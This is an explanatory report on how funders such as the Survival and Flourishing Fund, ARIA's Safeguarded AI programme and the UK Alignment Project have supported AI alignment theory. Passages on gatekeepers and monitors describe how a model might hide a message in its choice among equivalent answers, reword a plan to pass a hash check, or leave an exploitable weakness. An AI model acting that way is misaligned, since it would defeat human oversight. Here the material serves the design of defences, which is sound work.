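Less money was available for such projects after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, calculated that the fund's higher standard for grants would have ruled out 28% of those made earlier that year. In mid-2023 the managers also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still met the standard. At the same time, the fund was trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022 and employed Bergal. The standard peaked around September 2023 and was back to its early 2023 level by the following spring.

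The fund published no acceptance rate for theory, so the effect on speculative work is uncertain. Its preference for strong enthusiasm could have protected some unusual proposals, since a project that one manager loves may survive a cut that removes projects everyone merely likes. Newcomers without a track record would have found it harder to inspire that enthusiasm. Kosoy, Turner and Wentworth all had large grants approved in 2022–24, after years of earlier support. Cole Wyeth, who was just starting a PhD, received $50,000 to extend the AIXI model to agents that can reason about themselves, but Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, was supervising him.

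A delayed funding decision can also end a theoretical project, because a researcher living from grant to grant may have to take another job. The fund helped theory, at least indirectly, when it raised its standard for research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, partly because other funders now supported that work and partly to encourage other approaches.

### The fund closes

By 2026 the fund was spending mostly on AI risk, and its managers decided to close it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, said they were closing it because many other funders now made similar grants and the managers had more valuable things to do. Some of the grants he had been most excited about, including some to individuals, had also created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund.

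EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and started with about $1 million. The new fund will support technical safety and governance, usually with grants under $150,000, and plans to publish quarterly reports explaining representative grants. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds expects some of the best grants to be for ideas it would not have thought to request, which leaves room for theoretical work. But its main published argument for the fund is that AI safety lacks organisations able to use the large increase in donations it expects, and funding individual theorists does little to address that shortage.

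Parikh did not want the new team to inherit the old name, because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. This matters for theorists because many of their grants had depended on one manager's trust in them. The old managers kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million. They planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Habryka that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process.

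## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide on theory, and how much does it give?

The S-process (the S stands for "simulation") lets a donor give money through several evaluators who don't have to agree. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-wrote *Logical Induction* while at MIRI, helped develop it and set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Jaan Tallinn's support. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million. Its 2025 round came to $34.33 million, of which about $1.67 million (5%) went to agent foundations.

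Tallinn created the fund largely to avoid choosing the recipients himself, according to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer who has been an evaluator in three rounds. Mowshowitz writes that Tallinn wanted to be able to tell people truthfully that the decisions were out of his hands. Otherwise he would have had to worry that anyone who talked to him was trying to raise money. The arrangement also means that a grant rarely reflects just one person's reasons.

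### From curves to grants

An applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant before the evaluators will consider the application. This is a quick advance from one of the fund's "Speculators", chosen by Tallinn or an advisor to the fund. If the evaluators later recommend more than the advance, the applicant receives the difference, and if they recommend less, the applicant keeps the advance. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, individuals also need a charity to receive the money for them. John Wentworth, for example, receives his through Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

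The main process then has five steps:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do once the project has received a given amount. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero where more money would be useless.
2. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
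4. A program allocates the budget in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. At each step, it picks the evaluator whom Tallinn values most at that point, and gives the money to the project which that evaluator values most. It then updates all the curves.
5. Tallinn can adjust the results.

Suppose that two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, direct $100,000 each and have two applicants, a theorist and a policy group. Omar thinks the theorist's work is worthless and gives all his money to the policy group. Ruth likes both, but prefers the theorist. If the theorist has received T thousand dollars so far and the policy group P thousand, Ruth values the next dollar as follows:

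next dollar to the theorist = 10 × (1 − T/100)

next dollar to the policy group = 5 × (1 − P/200)

Ruth's money goes to the theorist at first. Once she and Omar have each spent about $67,000, she values another dollar to either the theorist or the policy group at about 3.3 points, so she divides the rest of her money between the two. The theorist ends up with $80,000 and the policy group with $120,000, of which $20,000 comes from Ruth.

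If both evaluators had needed to approve each grant, the theorist would have received nothing. Omar can try to change Ruth's mind, but he can't cancel her support by rating the theorist even lower. Tallinn has more power over the result. If he let Ruth direct only $50,000 and Omar $150,000, the theorist would receive $50,000, even though neither evaluator had changed their mind.

The example also shows that cheap research is at a disadvantage. If the theorist had made a credible case for using up to $200,000, and Ruth still rated the first dollar at 10 points, her second curve would fall half as fast and she would give the theorist the full $100,000. The theorist would gain $20,000 even though nobody thought better of the research. An organisation that wants to hire can make such a case more easily than a person who needs little more than a salary.

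The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the S-process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender" (evaluator) "is excited to fund" over those that excite everyone. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had a similar policy but could depart from it when they liked, while the S-process builds it into the calculation. In scientific peer review, a split among the reviewers usually counts against a proposal.

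### What did agent foundations receive in 2025?

Twelve people evaluated applications in 2025, six of them in the Main Track. Three were in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, and three were in the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help people who have little power. The fund also created a "Synthetic Mean", a simulated evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone else's.

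Seven entries clearly belong to agent foundations. Two are from the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), and one is from the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), Vanessa Kosoy's research group. The other four support research led by Wentworth, his collaborator David Lorell, Sam Eisenstat and James Payor.

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
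| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |
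| All seven | $634,000 | $691,000 | $342,000 | $1,667,000 |

The Fairness Track gave them nothing. This is only weak evidence that its evaluators thought poorly of theory, because they had been asked to look for something else and directed only $1.8 million. However, evaluators often supported applications from outside their own track, as the Freedom Track's did when they funded agent foundations.

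These seven entries seem to have had wider support than the S-process requires, since it allows a single enthusiast to fund a theorist. Six received money from both the Main Track and the Freedom Track, so each of the six probably had at least two backers. All seven received money from the Synthetic Mean, which supported fewer than a third of the other entries. Agent foundations got 9.6% of the Synthetic Mean's money, compared with 4.2% of the Main Track's and 4.9% of the Freedom Track's.

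An average can still hide a lot of disagreement, since one rating of 12 and eleven ratings of 0 have the same average as twelve ratings of 1. But evaluators could also publicly disown a grant, which the announcement marks with an asterisk. At least one evaluator disowned the grant to Zig Zag Technology and at least two disowned the grant to Ovelle Bio, but none disowned any of the theory grants.

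Tallinn's choice of whom to trust probably also mattered. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million, but it directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per evaluator, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. Some of the difference may be because some evaluators found less they wanted to fund.

### Which other grants might count as theory?

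MIRI received the third-largest award of the round, $1,607,000. The money was for MIRI as a whole, and by 2025 MIRI had moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. Counting the award as theory anyway would nearly double the total for agent foundations, to 9.5% of the round. MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of the award only by raising the same amount from other donors by the end of the year.

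Three other organisations do some theory but are harder to classify. Timaeus, which received $276,000, uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop during training, and tests its ideas on real models. The Topos Institute, which received $220,000, applies category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to many subjects besides AI. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Its award was $1,014,000, almost all in matching funds. Counting all three in full would raise theory's share from 5% to just over 9%.

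The fund also calculated where more money would have gone. In its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), an extra $15 million brings $450,000 to Timaeus and $260,000 to Topos, but only $40,000 to the charity that hosts Payor's research. The evaluators may have thought that Payor already had nearly as much as he could use, so the figures don't show that they valued his work less. They do suggest that a richer donor could not have expanded his kind of research much by giving him more.

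### How did the fund handle MIRI's conflicts of interest?

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president, were two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025. The fund's announcement lists both but includes no rule about conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, evaluators declared their conflicts and then voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to it.

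If the same rule applied in 2025, the $46,000 that MIRI received from the Main Track came from the other four evaluators. The Freedom Track supplied the remaining 97% of MIRI's award. Bourgon and Soares recusing themselves would explain this split, but so would the Freedom Track meeting most of MIRI's needs first. In the example above, Ruth gave little to a policy group she liked because Omar was already paying for it.

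The Main Track gave Eisenstat $251,000, more than it gave any of the other six entries. This grant raises a less obvious question, because MIRI was to receive half of the money on the programme's behalf and outsiders can't tell whether Bourgon or Soares contributed to the decision. One could argue for letting them contribute, since Soares helped write *Logical Induction* and could judge such work better than most people.

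Support for agent foundations did not depend on MIRI's leaders. The Freedom Track had half as many evaluators as the Main Track but gave the seven entries more money. Neither of its two named evaluators, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, works for MIRI. The third chose to remain anonymous, so nobody outside the fund can check that person's connections.

### Did anyone publish reasons?

The fund lists each grant's amount and purpose but not the arguments for it. For all seven agent foundations entries, the stated purpose is some form of "general support". Grant sizes don't reveal the reasoning either, since Eisenstat may have received the most only because the programme had more people to pay. Evaluators can publish their own curves and comments, but a curve would show only how much an evaluator valued a project, not why.

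In 2025 Mowshowitz saw the most value in organisations that influence the AI policies of governments and laboratories, but he still valued agent foundations and other technical research outside the dominant approach. This is a short version of the diversity defence. In his account of his general priorities, he does not argue that theory will provide guarantees about powerful AI.

He also makes two arguments to private donors that would help many theorists. He thinks donors should be most eager to fund work that they understand but large funders find hard to assess, since someone else has probably already funded the obvious choices. He also recommends unconditional grants to talented individuals, because people who must keep justifying their work to funders become less ambitious and less productive. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Hubinger similarly proposed "a sort of tenure" for good researchers.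 The S-process is an awkward way to provide tenure, since past grantees must reapply each round, often to different evaluators, and wait six to eight months for the result.

We can't assume that the rest of the Freedom Track shared Mowshowitz's reasons. He gave low priority to training new researchers, yet the track directed about $1 million to PIBBSS, which is known for its fellowships. His colleagues may have been responsible for much of that grant, and may also have had different reasons for funding theory. He also warns that he didn't have time to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb. Such evaluators will tend to fund theorists they already know by reputation, because few theoretical agendas are quick to understand.

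Tallinn's priorities guide the evaluators, but the fund allows them to support work outside those priorities, and they sometimes do. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he announced a page explaining his policies and a commitment for 2020–24, and he has since published yearly overviews of his giving. But the fund's announcements do not explain why he trusts one evaluator more than another, which would be the closest thing to his reasons for a theory grant.

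The subjects the fund has chosen for special rounds are another clue to Tallinn's interests. A 2024 round for hardware that could enforce or verify limits on the use of AI chips distributed $4.1 million. The three themes for 2026 are climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for arranging safety inspections between AI companies. None of this money was set aside for alignment theory, which has had to compete with everything else in the general rounds. That suggests theory was not among the causes he most wanted to promote, though he may have thought the general rounds already served it well.

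He sometimes bypasses the evaluators. In 2023 he gave Max Tegmark's group at MIT $1 million, though the S-process had recommended $223,000.

### How has support changed?

The fund's rounds have grown a great deal since the first one, which distributed $2.01 million in late 2019, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. They have also tended to end at or above the top of their estimates. The fund expected to distribute $10–20 million in 2025 and $14–28 million in the main round of 2026, and it exceeded both ranges by a wide margin. Support for agent foundations grew more slowly than the rounds did:

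| Round | Round total | Agent foundations | Share | Recipients counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $21.29 million | $1.08 million | 5.1% | Orthogonal, Payor, Jha |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | $1.68 million | 4.8% | The seven entries above |
| 2026, main round | $63.64 million | $1.93 million | 3.0% | Dovetail, Eisenstat, Payor, AFFINE |

The 2025 figures here are slightly higher because they include Speculation Grants that exceeded the evaluators' recommendations. All the shares are rough, since some of the other grantees do a little theory. Several 2023 grantees had only brief labels, such as "Hebbar Cognition Theory", and the count excludes them.

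In 2023 the S-process evaluators recommended nothing for the three recipients. Most of the money came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose largest funder was also Tallinn. Orthogonal, a group that works on formal goals for AI, kept a Speculation Grant of $275,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that Lightspeed made its decisions first, and that the fund took them into account to avoid giving anyone too much. The evaluators may therefore have thought that these theorists already had enough money.

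Only Payor received money in all three rounds: $266,000, $210,000 and $207,000. Renewals from changing groups of evaluators are somewhat better evidence of quality than renewals from one loyal supporter. But the fund has published no assessment of what he did with the earlier money, so the later evaluators may have relied partly on others' earlier support.

By 2026 the recipients had changed again. The largest grant in agent foundations, $1,019,000, went to Dovetail, a research group led by Alex Altair, who wrote *Agent foundations*. CORAL, Wentworth, Lorell and MIRI's general work do not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of 2026 grants. The list includes only successful applications, so they may have been turned down or may not have applied.

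Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder that year and paid for almost all of the theory, giving about $1.8 million of the $1.93 million for the four groups. Tallinn gave the other $130,000. Tallinn gave more across all the grants on the list, about $34 million including matching pledges, compared with roughly $29 million from Moskovitz. Agent foundations therefore received about 6% of Moskovitz's money and 0.4% of Tallinn's, although Tallinn had paid for all of it in 2025.

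Moskovitz may have given more weight to evaluators who liked theory, or the two men may have divided up grants that both were willing to make. The second explanation has some support, because many other grants were just as lopsided. For example, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention group, received $896,000 from Moskovitz and $31,000 from Tallinn. Tallinn's small share is therefore poor evidence that he had lost interest in theory.

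Moskovitz's share shows more clearly how much depends on the evaluators. Coefficient Giving, which he also funds, set a high bar for conceptual research in 2025. A year later, $1 million of his money went to Dovetail through the S-process, in which one enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded if they have enough money to direct.

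## Why did ARIA pay for mathematics, and how has its case changed?

ARIA, the British research agency, appoints programme directors, usually for three years, and lets them choose which projects to fund. In early 2024 one of them, David Dalrymple, set out the plan for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. He wanted to show that people could safely use very capable AI in places like power grids without trusting it. In its notice of the first funding call, ARIA compared the guarantees it hoped for to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

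### The gatekeeper

In the original programme thesis, Dalrymple objected that testers can only try a finite list of questions, while users can ask anything and can build a model into software that no tester imagined. Dalrymple wanted a stronger statement than tests can support:

for every starting condition C in an infinite family, Pr(harm, starting from C) ≤ p

A proof can establish this because it can cover infinitely many cases at once. The proof would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, the three components that Dalrymple and colleagues described. The programme's name for the whole arrangement was a gatekeeper. For an electricity grid, it might work like this:

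1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies and how a fault on one line affects the others.
2. The people affected agree on a specification. They might require that the controller has less than a one in a million chance of causing a blackout in the next hour that would not have happened if it had done nothing.
3. A powerful AI trains a neural network to run the grid. It also searches for a certificate that the network meets the specification.
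4. A simple program checks the certificate, and the network gets control only if the certificate passes.
5. A monitor compares the real grid with the model. If they start to differ, a simpler backup controller takes over.

A Lyapunov function can show that a grid will settle down after a disturbance, but the specification above is about probabilities, so it needs another kind of certificate. One candidate is a supermartingale. This is a danger score V for each state of the grid that is never negative, is at least 1 in any blackout, and on average never rises from one moment to the next. If such a score exists, then

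Pr(blackout, starting from state x) ≤ V(x)

The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with 1p, never borrows and plays only fair games. That gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £1. Finding a suitable score for a real grid may take a powerful AI, but checking the three conditions is much easier. A bad certificate would fail that check even if the AI were mistaken or dishonest.

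Nora Ammann worked on the programme from the start and took over from Dalrymple in 2026. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains how the backup controller makes the proof easier. The verifier only has to show that the grid will still be in a state from which the backup could rescue it a couple of steps ahead, not that the neural network will keep the grid safe forever. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over immediately.

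Dalrymple also had a political aim. The thesis includes a simple game theory model in which rivals decide whether to agree to use superhuman AI only behind such safeguards until the danger has passed. Dalrymple assumed that people currently expect the necessary research to take about 30 years and safeguarded AI to earn only 3% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime. On those figures, no one wants an agreement. If a successful programme changed the expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperating would become rational. The figures are guesses, but they explain why ARIA thought a demonstration in one industry could matter so much.

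### Why the mathematics came first

The programme had three parts, each meant to answer a different doubt. Some people doubted that anyone could define safety in the real world precisely enough to prove anything about it, so one part would develop the mathematics and software to do so. The machine learning part would address doubts that AI with such proofs could compete with ordinary AI, and the applications part would address doubts that anyone would use it.

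ARIA published its call for theory proposals first, in April 2024, because most of the plan depended on progress in the mathematics. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, about 6% of the programme's budget, with an estimated £1.9 million for a second phase. ARIA would decide on the second phase in March 2025, before choosing who would receive the £18 million set aside for machine learning. This resembles the option value defence, since ARIA could learn from a small early investment whether a larger one made sense. But ARIA also set a date for deciding whether to continue, which people who use that defence often don't do.

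The programme needed a common language for models. An engineer may describe a power line with differential equations, while an epidemiologist describes an outbreak as a series of random events. Each field has good tools for its own models, but a proof about the grid might need both, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. ARIA wanted a language in which people could write different kinds of models, join them and prove things about the result, including any neural networks it contained. Much of the work uses category theory, which is suited to joining different structures. Dalrymple hoped for something like Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of how to organise data, which led to the database language SQL.

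Applicants needed a "plausibly critical" problem, meaning one that the best plan for the whole language might well require someone to solve, but they did not need such a plan themselves. They had to define success precisely enough that proof-checking software could in principle recognise it, for example by naming three properties they hoped to prove. They also had to compare two or three approaches to the problem and explain how the project differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money. ARIA expected some of the problems to turn out to be the wrong ones, and let researchers switch to others after discussing it with the programme director.

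MIRI had struggled to tell Open Philanthropy which failures a given piece of its theory would prevent. ARIA's theorists had an easier task because other teams in the programme would turn their theory into software. ARIA also planned to survey its researchers twice a year about whether they were using one another's work. It wanted to approximate each project's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much a member adds to a team, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. Theorists can find one another's results very useful without producing anything that outsiders want, so ARIA tried to allow for this by also asking whether people outside the programme were excited about the work.

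### Twenty-two projects, one of them close to agent foundations

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, averaging roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each if it spent the full £3.5 million. Its list of theory projects now has 22 entries, 15 active and seven closed, though some may have joined after the first round. University researchers lead most of them, but some are led by independent researchers and small organisations. Mirco Giacobbe's group at Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, for example, and a philosopher, David Corfield, has a project on applied category theory. The list doesn't include ARIA's reasons for choosing each project.

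The project closest to agent foundations is "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Vanessa Kosoy. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported her even though its manager could not follow the theory. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo introduces the agenda with a general argument for precision, because anyone can debate what it means for an AI to have goals, but the question is too vague to settle. ARIA seems to have had a more specific use for Kosoy's ideas.

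An ordinary probability model gives each event a single probability. That works for storms, which have a long record, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that someone will sabotage a particular substation. One solution is to use a set of probability models and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 70 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a red ball is 30%, but the chance of drawing a black one could be anything from 0 to 70%, so a cautious guarantee has to allow for 70%.

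Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory of this kind, infra-Bayesianism, for AI safety. Computer scientists who study programs with random and unpredictable steps had independently arrived at much the same structure. An appendix to the original thesis lists questions for theorists, including whether the two versions can be unified.

This is a good example for the conceptual payoff defence, because an idea from a speculative safety agenda turned out to be relevant to a project with a different aim. But other researchers had found nearly the same idea, so ARIA might have managed without Kosoy's version.

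Kosoy's project is among the seven that have closed. An older version of the list, which still gives the programme's original aims, already marks it as closed, so ARIA's later change of plan was probably not the reason. The first grants were due to end by September 2025 anyway, and ARIA has not said whether Kosoy applied for more. The award is only weak evidence that ARIA believed in agent foundations, since Ammann wrote that the gatekeeper approach is a form of safety engineering, not an attempt at agent foundations, and that it tries to contain a powerful AI instead of giving it the right goals.

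### What a proof about a model can guarantee

Safeguarded AI justified its funding by the prospect of future guarantees more openly than any other programme discussed so far. But a proof applies only to a mathematical model, which may differ from the real world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the design of a navigation system that NASA's Perseverance rover used to land on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out certain design errors for every permitted input, but it could not show that the rover would land safely.

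Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software testing library that about a million developers use, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong.

One proposal criticized in the talk, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, was that machines for making DNA should have to prove that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro answered that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence was on an approved list. That is much more practical, but experts would still have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof wouldn't show whether they were right.

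In reply to the critics, Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if it can't predict the exact temperature. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation. It includes everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't, so if nothing harmful happens in the model, nothing harmful happens in reality.

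A model can be too cautious to be useful. If a model of the grid allows every power line to fail at once, no controller can pass. Hatfield-Dodds thought it absurd to claim that anyone could build useful models of this kind for serious safety problems. Ammann expected AI to help people build them, and gave the example of a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers could not easily simulate the soft rubber on the bat, so they approximated it with three springs, and the robot still learned to beat most people. Ammann acknowledged that nobody had proved how far the springs might differ from real rubber. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can work well, but not that people can prove in advance that it will.

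A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the proved limit on the chance of harm if the model is right, and q the chance that the model is wrong in a way that affects safety. Then

Pr(harm) ≤ p + q

Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a million and q is one in a thousand. The total risk could then be about one in a thousand, and a better proof would hardly reduce it. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, has rightly pointed out that the approach sets limits on the probability of harm and does not promise that failures will never happen. But the proved limit is p, and no proof within the model can establish q.

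Hatfield-Dodds also objects that monitoring a system would be pointless if its designers believed they had a guarantee. By the same arithmetic, monitoring is still useful, because the guarantee depends on the model being right and the model may be wrong. That dependence also makes ARIA's emphasis on the modelling language easier to understand. A language that can express several kinds of uncertainty, in a form that people can inspect, may help them find the mistakes that make q large.

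Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about scope is harder to answer. Advocates tend to discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, and advanced AI when arguing that it is important, though these are often different advocates. Ammann says the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify a safe conversation. Yet Ammann also recommends it for AI that can manipulate the people who talk to it.

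Ammann proposes letting such an AI answer only formal questions, and requiring a proof that its answer is the only correct one. The AI can then give the answer or refuse, but it can't hide a message in its choice of answer. Many practical problems, however, have more than one good solution. A power grid, for example, can meet the same demand with many different schedules. In those cases, Ammann would limit how much information the choice could carry, which gives weaker protection. The method also doesn't protect against powerful AI that other people run without a gatekeeper, so the political part of Dalrymple's plan was essential.

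Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old, and said the projects ARIA was funding should serve as tests.

### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million stage

In April 2025 ARIA published a call for a machine learning organisation. It planned to pay up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months, and then to give £18 million to one nonprofit. The winner would adapt leading AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers. It would work under tight security, because Dalrymple thought the results could make accidents less likely but also help people misuse AI.

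ARIA never chose a winner. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had told colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple cited the speed of AI progress as the reason. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of what ARIA had planned to pay a special team to do.

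ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools because faster progress had made them more valuable and the specialised AI less so. An AI that is good at writing proofs still needs a language to write them in and a checker that people can trust. In the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that people's ability to verify it has not kept up.

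Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their models, since it is harder to cheat on a proof than on a set of tests. He called this a win for both sides. But training with the tools would also help the companies build more capable AI, which could make it harder for the safety programme to keep up with them.

Ammann's thesis adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, a second cause that Dalrymple had not mentioned in the interview. This undermined the original argument more than AI progress did. Better AI could make a gatekeeper easier to build, but without an agreement the most dangerous systems might not be behind one. ARIA therefore turned to making society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

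Only part of the £18 million went to theorists. ARIA's tools also include a database for storing and checking very large proofs, and ways for people to review what AI agents have written. ARIA has not published how much of the transferred money paid for theory.

### What ARIA kept and what it dropped

| | Original plan | Plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A common language for models, specifications and proofs | The same, with AI agents as the heaviest users |
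| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit | Cancelled |
| First applications | Physical systems such as grids, supply chains and telecoms networks | Cybersecurity, with physical systems later |
| Route to wider safety | International agreement on gatekeepers | Making society more resilient |

If the main weakness of a proof is the model it relies on, cybersecurity is a better place to begin. People design programming languages and can state exactly what each instruction does, whereas nobody can write down the exact rules for tomorrow's electricity demand. A model of software can still miss things, because hardware can fail and attackers can find a route the model leaves out. ARIA therefore asks teams in its cybersecurity call to state which attacks and assumptions their proofs cover. The teams will build security software that is ready for practical use, working in eight-week stages.

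There is also good evidence that the method can work for software. In its HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA paid for formally verified software, and expert attackers then spent a long time trying to break into systems that used it, including a helicopter with people on board. Verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The method did not spread widely because the proofs took so much human labour, but AI can now do much of that work. The HACMS results are the best support so far for the future guarantee defence, but they concern software that people specified in detail, not the behaviour of an AI more capable than people.

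Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Proofs, which in the original plan would have let AI run the grid, would now protect it from attackers who use AI. One participant in the discussion of Ammann's reply thought better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Others answered that it could prevent the theft of powerful models. Both points seem right, because secure software limits the damage a misaligned AI could do but doesn't make the AI better aligned.

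The programme also depends more on other alignment research than its original argument suggested. Much of the gatekeeper's appeal was that people would not have to trust the AI behind it. In the thesis, Ammann still says that nobody should trust AI agents blindly, but adds that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Whether ARIA should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 is listed as an open question. A proof checker can catch a false proof, but it can't detect when an AI has helped people write a specification that doesn't mean what they intended.

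By 2026 ARIA had moved Safeguarded AI from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", where ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists it. The main argument for the mathematics has changed too. Ammann presents it as infrastructure that others can reuse, and expects the most important applications to appear after the programme ends in late 2027. This is closer to the conceptual payoff defence than to the promise of a guarantee. It is a safer argument, because a good modelling language could be useful even if nobody builds a gatekeeper for advanced AI. But ARIA will have spent the money before it can find out whether many people want to use the language.

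## What theory did the UK's Alignment Project ask for and fund?

ARIA also backed a second British fund, the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in July 2025. ARIA had built Safeguarded AI around one director's plan, but UK AISI published a long list of open questions, grouped by academic discipline, and invited researchers from any country to propose ways to answer them.

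### Who paid

The fund started with about £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. This was a lot of money for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, although its wider spending on AI safety was many times larger.

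OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of that. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI labs are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can try conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit a lab's plans. OpenAI wanted to fund research that would still be useful if today's leading methods stopped working on more advanced systems. In that case, it wrote, the field would especially need work "uncorrelated" with those methods.

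This combines the option value and diversity defences. OpenAI left the selection to UK AISI and paid for projects that reviewers had already vetted, so this doesn't show that OpenAI found any particular theory promising.

### Why UK AISI went looking for theorists

UK AISI's alignment team planned to work backwards from safety cases. It would sketch the argument a developer would need to make, look for the gaps, and turn each into a question that specialists in some existing field could recognise. It would then pay specialists who had never worked on alignment to answer these questions. UK AISI thought there were already enough well-defined problems to occupy about ten times as many theorists as the field had, and that people could solve most of them without understanding the whole safety case.

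The team believed that researchers who choose their own problems tend to pick elegant or easily tested ones and neglect others, even ones the whole argument depends on. It therefore concentrated on areas it considered underrated, including complexity theory, learning theory, information theory and game theory, and listed the most theoretical ones first.

One of the requested problems shows why these fields seemed relevant. If a model may choose among 1,024 equally good research plans, its choice can carry a hidden 10-bit message (2^10 = 1,024), or it might pick the one plan that leaves a weakness it can exploit later. Ammann met a similar difficulty with power grid schedules. UK AISI wanted a method that would force the model to choose at random. It pointed out that a hash function, which turns text into a number that is hard to predict, would not be enough. If only plans that gave a certain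 number were accepted, the model could reword its favourite plan until it gave that number.

Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, favoured provable guarantees because of this kind of adversary. On UK AISI's website, Lincoln argues that guarantees suit problems whose solutions must withstand optimisation pressure. A system trained hard enough to get a high score may find the rare case in which a safety method fails, and tests of typical cases would probably miss that case.

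UK AISI chose honesty as the first property to aim for. People could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm, and could get the information they need to keep the system safe. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. Debate is one way to train systems to be honest, and many of the fund's most detailed questions were about debate.

### What a better theorem about debate would do

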